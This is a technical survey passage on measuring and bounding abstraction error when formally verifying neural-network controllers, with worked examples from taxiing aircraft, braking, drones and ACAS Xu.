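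The test case was an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. No one has a mathematical description of all the images a camera might record, so a second network generates images from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof therefore covers only images that this network can produce. The grid had 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide. Starting from a single cell, an earlier method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Analysing the network and dynamics together reduced this to 40, and combining the two steps reduced it to 25.

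The exact surplus is unknown because computing it requires the exact reachable set, but it can be bounded from both sides. Simulated runs show states that the system can certainly reach, so the surplus is at most the part of the computed set that no simulation visits. Comparing two sound methods gives a lower bound. When the aircraft had settled near the centre of the taxiway, the earlier method gave 661 reachable cells and the two-step method gave 240. Both sets contain the true one, so at least 421 of the 661 cells were surplus.

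Overestimation of the reachable states tends to compound, because a wider set of states makes the network harder to approximate, which widens the next set further. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Polar, a tool that replaces the controller with a polynomial and an interval for the error. In the paper's example, the interval grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

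### Why faster control can be harder to verify

A controller that acts more often can be harder to verify, even though it can usually correct deviations sooner. Cai and colleagues found this with an emergency braking system that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. Its controller acted 20 times per second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 × 100 grid of cells. When they rounded to cells after every step, they could not prove any cell safe, not even the one with the greatest distance and almost no speed.

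The cause was multi-step error. In that cell the car is at least 59.4 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step. From positions close enough to the cell's edge, the car can cross into the next cell, and the abstract model then includes all of that cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. On the next step it can cross another border in the same way. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the abstract car has reached the obstacle, while the real one has moved at most a metre and a half.

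Combining three steps allowed Cai and colleagues to prove 2,669 cells safe. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 of the others, and 38.7 per cent of all cells remained undecided. Slowing the controller reduced this share:

| Control frequency | Undecided cells | Increase in cells found unsafe by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 38.7% | – |
| 10 Hz | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 Hz | 3.5% | 4.4% |

The slower controllers were slightly worse at stopping the car, but their proofs covered much more of the state space. An engineer who chose the controller with the largest verified region would pick the one that was worst of the three at stopping the car.

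ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same pattern on the taxiing aircraft. They could prove that it stays on the runway from 90 per cent of cells with the controller acting at 1 Hz, 89 per cent at 2 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. At 100 Hz the aircraft moves only 5 centimetres between control actions, a fraction of a cell's width.

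ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues treated the controller as acting continuously, so that the length of a verification step no longer depends on the control frequency. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear function and an interval for its error. This raised the share of cells that passed to 84 per cent. However, verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the error intervals for about 80 per cent of the cells. Among the rest, the tools found a few states where the network exceeded its interval by about 5 per cent. Widening the intervals by 10 per cent left 83 per cent of cells passing, but most of the intervals remained unproven. The result is therefore strong evidence that the low pass rates at high frequencies come from the method, but it does not yet prove safety.

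### Neural abstractions

The dynamics themselves can also be too complex for a verification tool. A *neural abstraction* replaces them with a small neural network and treats the remaining error as a disturbance. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network $\mathcal N$ so that for every state $x$ in the region of interest

$$\|f(x)-\mathcal N(x)\|\le\varepsilon,$$

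and then verify the system

$$\dot x=\mathcal N(x)+d,\qquad \|d\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The disturbance $d$ may take any permitted value at any time, including $d=f(x)-\mathcal N(x)$, which reproduces the real dynamics exactly. Every real trajectory is therefore also a trajectory of the abstract model, so the abstraction is sound. If the original system already has a disturbance of size up to $\delta$, the network's own error may be at most $\varepsilon-\delta$.

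A training program and a solver alternate to find the bound. The program fits the network to sampled states. The solver, which checks formulas over the whole continuous region, then searches for a state where the error exceeds the proposed bound. If it finds one, that state and others nearby are added to the training data, and training resumes. If it proves that no such state exists, the bound is certified. The loop resembles counterexample-guided refinement, except that each counterexample changes the training data.

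For example, suppose the dynamics contain the term $x^2$ for air resistance, with $x$ between 0 and 1. A network that computes $0.5x+\max(0,x-0.5)$ matches $x^2$ exactly at the sampled points 0, 0.5 and 1. If the proposed error bound is 0.04, the solver can return the counterexample $x=0.25$, where the network gives 0.125 and the true value is 0.0625. Retraining might lower the whole curve by 1/32. The error would then be at most 1/32 (about 0.031) everywhere, so the solver could certify the bound.

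The network uses functions like $\max(0,x)$, so it divides the state space into regions with straight sides and has a linear formula in each. These regions act as cells, and training determines their shapes. Abate and colleagues compared them with a regular mesh of triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The neural network's figures are averages over the runs that succeeded, out of ten.

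| System | Mesh regions | Mesh error bound | Neural regions | Neural error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 32 | 0.33 | 27 | 0.077 |
| Steam governor | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | 128 | 0.86 | 75 | 0.15 |

The neural bounds are four to six times smaller than the mesh bounds, with a similar or smaller number of regions. The comparison somewhat favours the networks because the mesh bounds come from a general formula that can overstate the actual error.

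These are all errors in the state's rate of change, so their effect on the state itself depends on how much time passes and whether trajectories converge or separate. If trajectories converge at rate 1, an error of 0.077 in the rate of change moves the state by at most 0.06 in 1.5 time units. If they separate at rate 1, the bound is 0.27 after the same time and continues to grow exponentially.

Abate and colleagues used neural abstractions to prove safety for all six of their test systems. Flow\*, an established verification tool, could not handle three of these because their equations contain roots whose slopes become infinite at zero, and its error estimate diverged on a fourth. But on the jet engine system, Flow\* took 1.3 seconds, while the neural abstraction took 215, of which the solver used 194. Certifying the bound is the main obstacle to larger systems. The test systems had at most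 three variables and time horizons of at most two units, and none contained a neural controller.

### Training the controller on cells

An engineer who can still choose how to train the controller can remove the controller's share of the abstraction error before verification. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the network receives the borders of the current cell as its input instead of the exact state. It therefore takes the same action everywhere in the cell, and a single query gives that action. The method works with standard training algorithms and networks of any size, because verification doesn't require analyzing the network's internals.

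In the lane-keeping example, a controller trained this way might choose $u=-0.45$ for all offsets between 0.8 and 1.0. The next offset is then between 0.35 and 0.55, and the verifier computes this range exactly, without the surplus from treating state and action separately. But the controller is easier to verify partly because it is less precise. It no longer corrects differences within the cell, so its range is twice as wide as the original controller's range from 0.4 to 0.5.

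The dynamics and the rounding to cells still contribute error. In Jin and colleagues' example of a car on a hill, a cell covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. After one action, the possible positions run from 0.11 to 0.39 and the speeds from 0.015 to 0.025. This box overlaps four cells, whose total area is almost six times its own, and the next step starts from all four.

On four standard control tasks, Jin and colleagues' controllers performed about as well as those from ordinary training and were faster to verify. Finer cells improved performance but made verification take more computation. Trainify, a framework published in 2022, put verification inside the training loop. When a property failed, it used the counterexample to refine the cells and then trained the controller again.

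Tian and colleagues built the cells into the network as a fixed first layer and developed a tool called BBReach to compute the reachable states. BBReach merges neighbouring sets, which keeps their number from growing exponentially. They report that it gives tighter results faster than tools that approximate the inside of the network, and that their controllers earn rewards similar to those of ordinary ones. None of these methods can verify an existing controller, since engineers have to train a new one.

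### Compressing tables without losing soundness

Some engineers avoid the verification problem by computing a controller directly from a finite abstract model. This controller is a table of safe actions for each cell, and both it and the transition table grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A neural network can store the controller table in far less memory, but its errors would invalidate the guarantee. Earlier networks that compressed tables for aircraft collision avoidance had this weakness.

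In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) correct their network's errors instead of trying to eliminate them. The network predicts, for each cell and action, the centre and size of a box that contains the possible next states. After training, they compare its output with every entry in the original table and record the largest errors. If the centre is wrong by at most 0.3 and the distance from the centre to the sides by at most 0.1, extending every predicted box by 0.4 on each side guarantees that it contains the original box. This guarantee does not depend on the network generalising to new data, because the comparison covers the whole table.

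The correction preserves every behaviour of the finite model but adds extra ones, because one badly predicted entry enlarges all the boxes. Majumdar and colleagues correct the finished controller differently. They find every cell where the network chooses an action that the original table does not allow, and store a valid action for that cell in a small list of exceptions. Together, the network and the list provide a valid action in every cell.

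On average, the method reduced memory use by a factor of about 130,000 when computing the controller and about 7,000 when running it, but it requires a longer computation beforehand. The guarantee applies only to the finite model, so any error between that model and the continuous system needs a separate bound.

### Comparing two networks in the same loop

Engineers often retrain a controller after verifying it and would like to reuse the old proof. To do so, they need a bound on how far the new closed-loop system can depart from the old one. Showing that the two networks give similar outputs for the same input is not enough, because after the first step the two systems are in slightly different states and the networks no longer receive the same input.

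Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore allow the inputs to differ as well. Two networks $K_1$ and $K_2$ are *$(L,\varepsilon)$-conformant* if for all states $x$ and $y$ in the region of interest

$$\|K_1(x)-K_2(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|+\varepsilon.$$

For an environment with linear dynamics, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, each step multiplies the distance between the two systems by at most $r=\|A\|+\|B\|L$ and adds at most $\|B\|\varepsilon$. If both start in the same state, their distance after $k$ steps is at most

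$$\|B\|\,\varepsilon\,\frac{r^k-1}{r-1}.$$

If the old loop's reachable set always stays further than this from the unsafe region, the new loop is also safe for those $k$ steps.

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues join the two networks into a single network that takes both states as input and outputs the distance between the states and the distance between the actions. An existing verification tool then searches for a pair of states that violates the inequality. Finding a violation usually took seconds, while proving that none existed took longer, especially for large networks.

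They tested the bound on a simulated rocket landing with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=2$. In one version of the dynamics, $r$ is 1.101, and the bound on the distance is 3.2 after 10 steps and about 30,000 after 100. In a more stable version, $r$ is 0.901, and the bound is 1.3 after 10 steps and never exceeds 2.03. The actual distance was always below the bound, and was closer to it in the stable version.

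The bound is loose because it ignores the direction in which the controller acts. In the lane-keeping example, $A$ and $B$ are 1 and $L$ is 0.5, so $r$ is 1.5, although the controller halves the distance between two cars at every step. Treating state and action separately in reachability analysis is the same error. For a system that is unstable without its controller, $r$ is greater than 1, so the bound grows exponentially even if the controller stabilizes the system.

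## Estimating the gap from runs of the system

Most of the bounds so far require equations for the dynamics, or at least the probability of every transition. Nobody has either for a car in traffic, so engineers must estimate the gap from runs of the system. Without a margin of error and a *confidence level*, an estimate is of little use for safety, because engineers can't tell how wrong it might be. At 95 per cent confidence, if they repeated the whole data collection many times, the interval they calculate would contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. Computer scientists call an estimate with both a margin of error and a confidence level *probably approximately correct* (PAC).

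The most direct estimate compares the abstract model's failure probability with the failure rate in actual runs. Suppose the abstract model gives 0.020, and the runs show with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability lies between 0.015 and 0.035. The gap is then at most 0.015 at the same confidence. This bound applies only to the property tested and the starting conditions of those runs. Runs from random states in the ten-state cell would show almost no gap, even though the error at the blind spot is 0.45.

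### How many runs are enough

For an event with true probability $p$ and observed frequency $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If this chance may be at most $\alpha$, the number of runs must be at least

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 18,400 runs. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many, or 1.84 million. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent while keeping the margin at 0.01 only about doubles the number, to 38,000.

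The inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, and this generality makes it wasteful for rare failures. If 1,000 runs contain no failure, it shows only that the failure probability is at most 3.9 per cent. An exact calculation does much better. The chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5 per cent is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

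For 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.30 per cent. Getting it below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 such runs, and below one in a million takes about three million. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same reasoning to any number of failures. One failure in 1,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.47 per cent. A two-sided interval splits the 5 per cent between its two ends, which raises the upper limit after zero failures in 1,000 runs to 0.37 per cent.

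The driving study by Nie and colleagues gives a real crash rate of 0.00 per cent for cruise control but does not state how many runs this figure is based on. Each controller ran 1,000 times to collect data, so 1,000 is a reasonable inference. If it is right, the exact limit is 0.30 per cent, and any true crash rate up to that is compatible with the result. The abstract models gave 0.06 and 0.19 per cent, so the result does not distinguish between them. A controller that crashes in 0.19 per cent of runs would complete 1,000 runs without a crash about 15 per cent of the time. At the intersection, the real collision rate of 20.8 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 18.3 to 23.5 per cent, again assuming 1,000 runs. Two of the three abstract predictions lie inside this interval, and the multi-step model's 17.33 per cent is clearly too low.

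### The losses of a latent model

Runs can also show the error of each step, and that error affects many properties at once. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) do this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in continuous environments with unknown dynamics. They train a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. Its input is recorded runs of the controller, and its codes are discrete, so each code acts as a cell.

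Training also produces transition probabilities and rewards for the codes, a small set of abstract actions, and a simplified copy of the controller that assigns an action to each code. The codes, actions, probabilities and rewards form a *latent model*, an ordinary finite MDP that PRISM or Storm can check. Networks of this type often stop using most of their codes, which would put nearly all states into a few cells. Delgrange and colleagues counter this by replaying some recorded transitions more often than others during training.

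Two *losses* measure how far the latent model departs from the environment:

$$L_R=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\hat a)\sim\xi}\big|R(s,\hat a)-\hat R(\phi(s),\hat a)\big|$$

$$L_P=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\hat a)\sim\xi}\,D\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,\hat a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),\hat a)\big)$$

Here $P_\phi$ is the true distribution over the next cell, $D$ is the total variation distance, and $\xi$ is the distribution of states and actions when the simplified controller runs for a long time. Both losses are averages over visited states. The method builds on the DeepMDP framework (Gelada et al., 2019), which also has losses that cover the entire state space, but these are often impossible to measure.

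The losses lead to a bound on value by the same argument that bounds the worst-case error. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average error in value over $\xi$, and let $K$ be the largest difference between the values of two cells in the latent model. The average error at the present state is at most the reward loss, plus the effect of misplaced probability, plus the discounted average error at the next state. After a long run, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so the average error there is also $\bar\Delta$:

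$$\bar\Delta\le L_R+\gamma K L_P+\gamma\bar\Delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\bar\Delta\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

If rewards span a range of 1, $K$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because the latent model is finite, engineers can often compute a much smaller value for $K$. With $\gamma=0.95$, exact rewards and $L_P=0.02$, the bound is 7.6 for $K=20$ and 0.76 for $K=2$. Delgrange and colleagues also use the losses to bound the average bisimulation distance between the concrete states and their codes.

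The method rests on three assumptions. First, the system must be *ergodic*, meaning that in the long run it visits the same states in the same proportions wherever it starts. Tasks that restart after every episode meet this condition, which allows $\bar\Delta$ to appear on both sides of the inequality. Second, rewards must lie between −½ and ½, which can be achieved by rescaling them if their limits are known. Third, states with different labels, such as crashes and safe states, must have different codes.

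The reward loss is easy to estimate because each recorded transition includes the reward. The transition loss is harder to estimate because the system almost never visits the same state twice in a continuous environment, so each state provides only one example of what happens next. An engineer can instead average $1-\hat P(D\mid\phi(s),\hat a)$, where $D$ is the cell that the system actually entered, because its expected value is never below the true loss. In the ten-state cell with equal weights, the expected average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, close to the true average distance of 0.09. But if all ten states crashed with probability 0.5, the estimate would be 0.5 even though the latent model would be exact. Randomness in the environment raises the estimate even when the model has no error, so the estimate works best for nearly deterministic systems.

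By Hoeffding's inequality, about 21,900 independent transitions are enough to estimate both averages to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. But with $\gamma=0.95$ and $K=20$, the value bound multiplies the transition loss by 380, so a margin of 0.01 adds 3.8 to the bound. Reducing that 3.8 to 0.1 would take about 32 million transitions. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so estimating from them takes even more.

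Like the MAE, these averages can hide a large error in a rarely visited state just before a crash, even when engineers estimate them precisely. The bound also applies only to the simplified copy of the controller, so engineers who verify the copy and then install the original network have no guarantee for the original.

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) avoid the second problem by learning the latent model and the controller together, so no separate copy is needed. They apply the method to environments made up of rooms. Each room has a learned policy for every exit, and a planner decides which exit to take. The average abstraction errors of the rooms then bound the error in the probability that the whole controller reaches its target safely.

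The average error in a room depends on where the robot enters, which the planner affects. The method therefore estimates the entrance probabilities under a planner that chooses exits at random. If the final planner uses one door ten times as often as the random one did, the average error in the room beyond it could be up to ten times as large. In a test on a grid with adversarial moving obstacles, a standard learning algorithm failed to find a policy that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The composed controller reached the target with high probability, and its results were close to the latent models' predictions.

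### Interval models from simulator data

Sampled data can support a guarantee for every state only if something connects the sampled states to the others. *DARSY* uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ of the dynamics, which limits how far apart two nearby states can be after one step under the same action and random disturbance. The tool resets a simulator to the centre of each cell and records many next states for each action. From a state at distance $d$ from the centre, the same action and disturbance lead to a point at most $Ld$ from the recorded next state. The tool therefore draws a region around each recorded next state that is large enough to cover this distance for every state in the cell.

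Suppose 600 of 1,000 sampled regions lie entirely inside a target cell and another 100 partly overlap it. From any starting state in the original cell, between 600 and 700 of the sampled disturbances would lead to the target. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit for 600 and the upper limit for 700 give an interval for the transition probability that accounts for both sampling error and the differences between the merged states.

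All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the tool divides the permitted chance of error among them. With a million intervals and an overall confidence of 99.9 per cent, each may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The upper limit after zero hits in 1,000 samples is then 2.1 per cent, about six times the limit for a single interval at 95 per cent. This is a small increase for a million intervals, but if the limit applied to every cell on the grid, 48 crash cells would be enough to make a crash certain in the worst case. *DARSY* therefore uses a first batch of samples to select the likely successor cells. A second, independent batch gives the intervals for those cells and one more for landing anywhere else, which counts as failure.

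The table shows lower bounds on the probability of success, certified with 99.9 per cent confidence, for four of the tool's test problems. The last column gives the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs of the controller built from 100,000 samples.

| Task | 1,000 samples per cell and action | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
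| Small vehicle in 2 dimensions | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Temperature control, 1 dimension | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum with normal noise | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 |

For the car and the small vehicle, nearly all of the apparent risk at 1,000 samples disappeared with more data, so it came from sampling uncertainty. In temperature control, the certified bound was still 0.45 below the simulated rate at 100,000 samples. A two-layer model, which adds limits for groups of cells, raised that bound from 0.548 to 0.800 with the same number of samples. Both the looseness of plain intervals and the amount of data therefore affect the bound in temperature control.

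The best result for the car on the hill needed about 75 billion transitions, for 250,000 cells and three actions. Building the abstraction from them took 17 minutes on a laptop, but a physical car that made ten transitions per second would need more than 200 years. For a single starting state, simulating the finished controller takes far less computation. One thousand successful runs prove a success probability of at least 0.993 at the same confidence, compared with 0.974 from the abstract model. The abstract model also gives a bound for every starting state on the grid and a way to find the controller.

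The guarantee is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant, which the user has to supply. *DARSY* also builds its own controller rather than testing an existing one. To apply the same technique to a given neural network, an engineer would need a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop, and none exists if the network's output jumps.

### Abstractions of perception

Cai and colleagues needed a second network to generate camera images for their taxiing aircraft. Engineers can avoid modelling images by using an *abstraction of perception*, which relates the true state directly to the estimates that the controller may receive. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) list several forms in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. The simplest is a fixed error probability or noise level. Another, the *perception contract*, is a limit on the estimation error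 tight enough to prove the closed loop safe, for instance that the estimated distance from the lane centre is always within 20 centimetres of the true one.

Such an abstraction is approximate because the real network may break the contract on some images, and tests can only estimate how often. If 10 of 1,000 test images break it, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent. The chance of at least one violation in a run of 51 steps could then be over 80 per cent. A violation does not necessarily cause a crash, but the proof does not cover runs that contain one.

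Peper and colleagues replace the single limit with intervals for the whole distribution of errors. Each state of their abstract model combines a cell for the true state with a cell for the estimate. They collect 100 or 200 estimates in every cell, count how often the error falls in each range, and calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals for these frequencies. They know the controller and the dynamics, so they can calculate the next cells.

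The method was tested on a simulated agent that moves to a waypoint using noisy estimates, and on a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill while a vision network estimates its position. In both cases the abstract model covered 100 per cent of the real runs. But the overlap between the observed and abstract transitions, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was only about 0.2. Given full coverage, the abstract model therefore permits about five transitions for every one observed. Some of the other four may be real transitions that the data missed, but many are probably transitions that the real system cannot make.

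A model that covers every recorded run can still be unsound. The printed algorithm calculates the next cells from the corners of each cell, so it can miss an action that the controller chooses only inside the cell. It also calculates intervals only for errors that occurred in the data, but an error that is absent from 200 estimates may still have a true rate of 1.5 per cent. The stated 95 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately, not to all 576 cells of the waypoint task together.

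The surplus has a large effect on the verified probabilities. For the waypoint task, the abstract model guarantees a success probability of 0.58, while every simulated run under the same conditions succeeded. The 99 per cent interval from the simulations starts at 0.995, so the abstraction accounts for at least 0.41 of the apparent 0.42 risk of failure. In a separate comparison, reducing the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998. For the car on the hill, the reported guarantee is 0.9991, but it applies to two starting states near the goal. In one of them, the car is at top speed and about four steps from the goal.

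### Decision-tree copies of a policy

Engineers can also replace the controller with a simpler copy instead of abstracting what it perceives. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while they search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. They trained a *decision tree* for each drone on 100,000 recorded decisions of the neural policy. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For teams of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of new cases. Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into PRISM's language and compared PRISM's results with 10,000 simulated episodes of the original networks.

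| Property | Tree model | Neural policies | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The safety estimates are within 0.6 points of the simulated values, and all three are on the cautious side. The estimates for the other properties are off by up to 4.4 points, even though the trees and networks are the same. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occur. Only 7 per cent of them happen when a drone is within two cells of another, while 68 per cent happen in crowded areas, where communication is most complex. The average agreement of 97.9 per cent is therefore of little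 use for judging the error in a property without knowing which states the other 2.1 per cent come from.

No useful theoretical bound supports the figure of 0.6. If the tree and the network disagree with probability 0.021 at each of 200 steps, the paper's worst-case bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to a probability, which is meaningless. The compounding formula from the failure-probability bounds gives 0.99, which is hardly more useful. The only evidence that the tree model is accurate is therefore the simulation, which covers three of the five safety properties and six of all 18 properties.

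One of the paper's error calculations is also wrong. To keep the model small, Farooq and Iqbal verify the drones in pairs and add up the collision probabilities. Seven drones make 21 pairs, so an error of 0.08 percentage points in each could add 1.68 points. The verified collision probability for seven drones is 0.41 per cent, so the total could reach 2.09 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal state that it would stay well below the permitted 1 per cent.

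The simulated runs are enough on their own to estimate the collision rate. Twenty collisions in 10,000 episodes is a rate of 0.2 per cent, with an exact upper limit of 0.29 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The trees are more useful for finding out why collisions happen, because an engineer can read the 8 to 15 questions that lead to a dangerous action.

### Simulation-gap functions

Nearly all of these estimates come from simulators, which have errors of their own. A *simulation-gap function* measures the difference between a simple model and a more realistic one separately for every state and action. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, compare a mathematical model $\hat f$ with a detailed physics simulator $f$ and look for a function $g$ such that

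$$|f_i(x,u)-\hat f_i(x,u)|\le g_i(x,u)$$

for every state $x$, action $u$ and component $i$ of the next state. Earlier work by Akella and colleagues expressed the gap as a single number with a probabilistic guarantee. A function can be small where the model is accurate and large where it is not, for example near the limits of a tyre's grip.

The method runs both models from a grid of states and actions and trains a neural network to stay above every observed difference. To cover the points between the samples, it adds a margin

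$$L_g\sqrt{\epsilon_x^2+\epsilon_u^2}+L_x\epsilon_x+L_u\epsilon_u,$$

where $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the largest distances from any state and action to the nearest sample, $L_g$ limits how fast the network's output changes, and $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how fast the true difference changes with the state and the action. The verifier can then treat $g$ plus this margin as a disturbance of limited size, just as neural abstractions treat the error of their network.

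In a test with a wheeled robot, a controller designed for the mathematical model alone hit an obstacle in the simulator, while one designed with the gap function avoided the obstacles and reached its target. A second test, with a pendulum, had the same outcome. Including the gap helped in both tests, but the formal guarantee for the robot is weaker than these results suggest. The learned gap was at most 0.11 in one direction. With the published constants, the margin is 10 × 0.0172 plus about 0.025, or roughly 0.20, so the guaranteed bound can be as large as 0.31, which is more than the robot can move in that direction in one step (0.3). A denser grid or a smoother network would reduce the margin, but collecting the data and training the network already took a day and a half for this simple robot.

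The constants $L_x$ and $L_u$ are estimated from data, so the bound is certain only if the estimates are not too low. The comparison also covers only the simulator. Extending it to a physical robot, which Sangeerth and Jagtap leave to future work, would require measuring the robot's response at a similarly dense set of states and actions.

### Changes in operating conditions

A confidence level allows for bad luck in sampling, but not for later changes in the system or its surroundings. Suppose that in clear weather the blind spot accounts for 0.1 per cent of visits to the ten-state cell, so that 0.05 per cent of visits end in a crash. An engineer who records 1,000 visits will see no crash about 61 per cent of the time, and will then correctly conclude that the crash rate is below 0.30 per cent. If fog raises the blind spot's share to 10 per cent, the crash rate rises to 5 per cent, about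 17 times the engineer's limit, even though the concrete system's transition probabilities have not changed.

Other estimates that average over visits, such as the losses of a latent model, also stop being valid when the car takes a new route or engineers retrain the controller. Intervals and gap functions that hold for every state in a region remain valid after such a change, but not if the dynamics change, for instance on a wet road or with worn tyres. Perception abstractions also depend on lighting, weather and the camera. For the drones, the verified probabilities assume that the team starts from random positions on the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starting positions could change the results.

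Part of the old result can be kept if the size of the change is bounded. If the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new runs is at most $D$, the failure probability can rise by at most $D$. With a distance of 0.05, an upper bound of 0.30 per cent would become 5.3 per cent. But measuring $D$ requires runs under the new conditions, and an engineer could use those runs to estimate the new failure rate directly.

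Peper and colleagues use new runs to check whether the old abstract model still applies. For each cell, they calculate the probability, given the new data, that the new distribution of perception errors lies within the old intervals, and then take the median over all cells. Under unchanged conditions, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78. When they shifted the agent's position estimates by 2.45 to 3.00 units, the median fell to 0 in all ten cases, and the success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent.

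This separates the two groups perfectly, but the test left out smaller shifts because it was unclear whether the old model still covered them. Those are the cases where an engineer would most need help. The median is also a risky choice for safety because it can stay high even if almost half of the cells no longer fit. Taking the lowest value instead would protect against this, but Peper and colleagues found that it was often low simply because some cells had little data.

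Controllers that continue to learn after installation change their own operating conditions. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that current estimates of abstraction error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. His example is a delivery robot that trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that use it never appeared in the data. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as new data arrive and treating rarely visited areas as uncertified until those data arrive, which a run-time monitor could enforce. This is a research agenda and has not been tested. Until such methods exist, each retrained controller needs new runs, because 1,000 runs of the old controller without a failure do not bound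 the failure rate of the new one.

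## What a measured gap can support in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A result proved on an abstract model can serve as evidence in it if four conditions hold:

- The model covers every behaviour of the concrete system that could cause harm.
- Any remaining error makes the system look more dangerous than it is, never safer.
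- The error bound applies to the property in the claim, such as the probability of a collision within an hour.
- The model and the bound are valid in the conditions in which the system will operate.

The mean absolute error (MAE) can be tiny even if a model meets none of these conditions. One badly wrong cell among 2,000 barely changes it. If that cell wrongly rules out a crash at the next step, the model omits a harmful behaviour and understates the danger. The MAE also covers only one step, while the claim concerns an hour of driving. If fog puts the car in the bad cell more often, the crash rate rises but the MAE stays the same.

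When a model underestimates the probability of failure, engineers can correct for this by adding a bound on the error to the model's estimate, but only if the bound also covers states that no run has reached.

### Collisions in a compressed controller

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used an MDP to compute the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a large table. They then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory. Given the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, a network recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action.

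These networks became a popular test for verification tools, but most studies checked only single decisions. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving such properties can't establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and on the networks' later advice.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

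They rounded the state before it reached the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in a cell then produce the same advisory, which a single run of the network reveals. The search works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small pieces (1,267,200 in the first attempt).
2. For each piece, calculate exactly which states lead into it one second later under a given advisory.
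3. Run the network on the rounded version of those states, and keep only the cells where it gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range. In the second case, the search has found a path from a legitimate starting point to a collision.
5. Replay that path in the original system without rounding. If there is no collision, use smaller rounding steps and search again.

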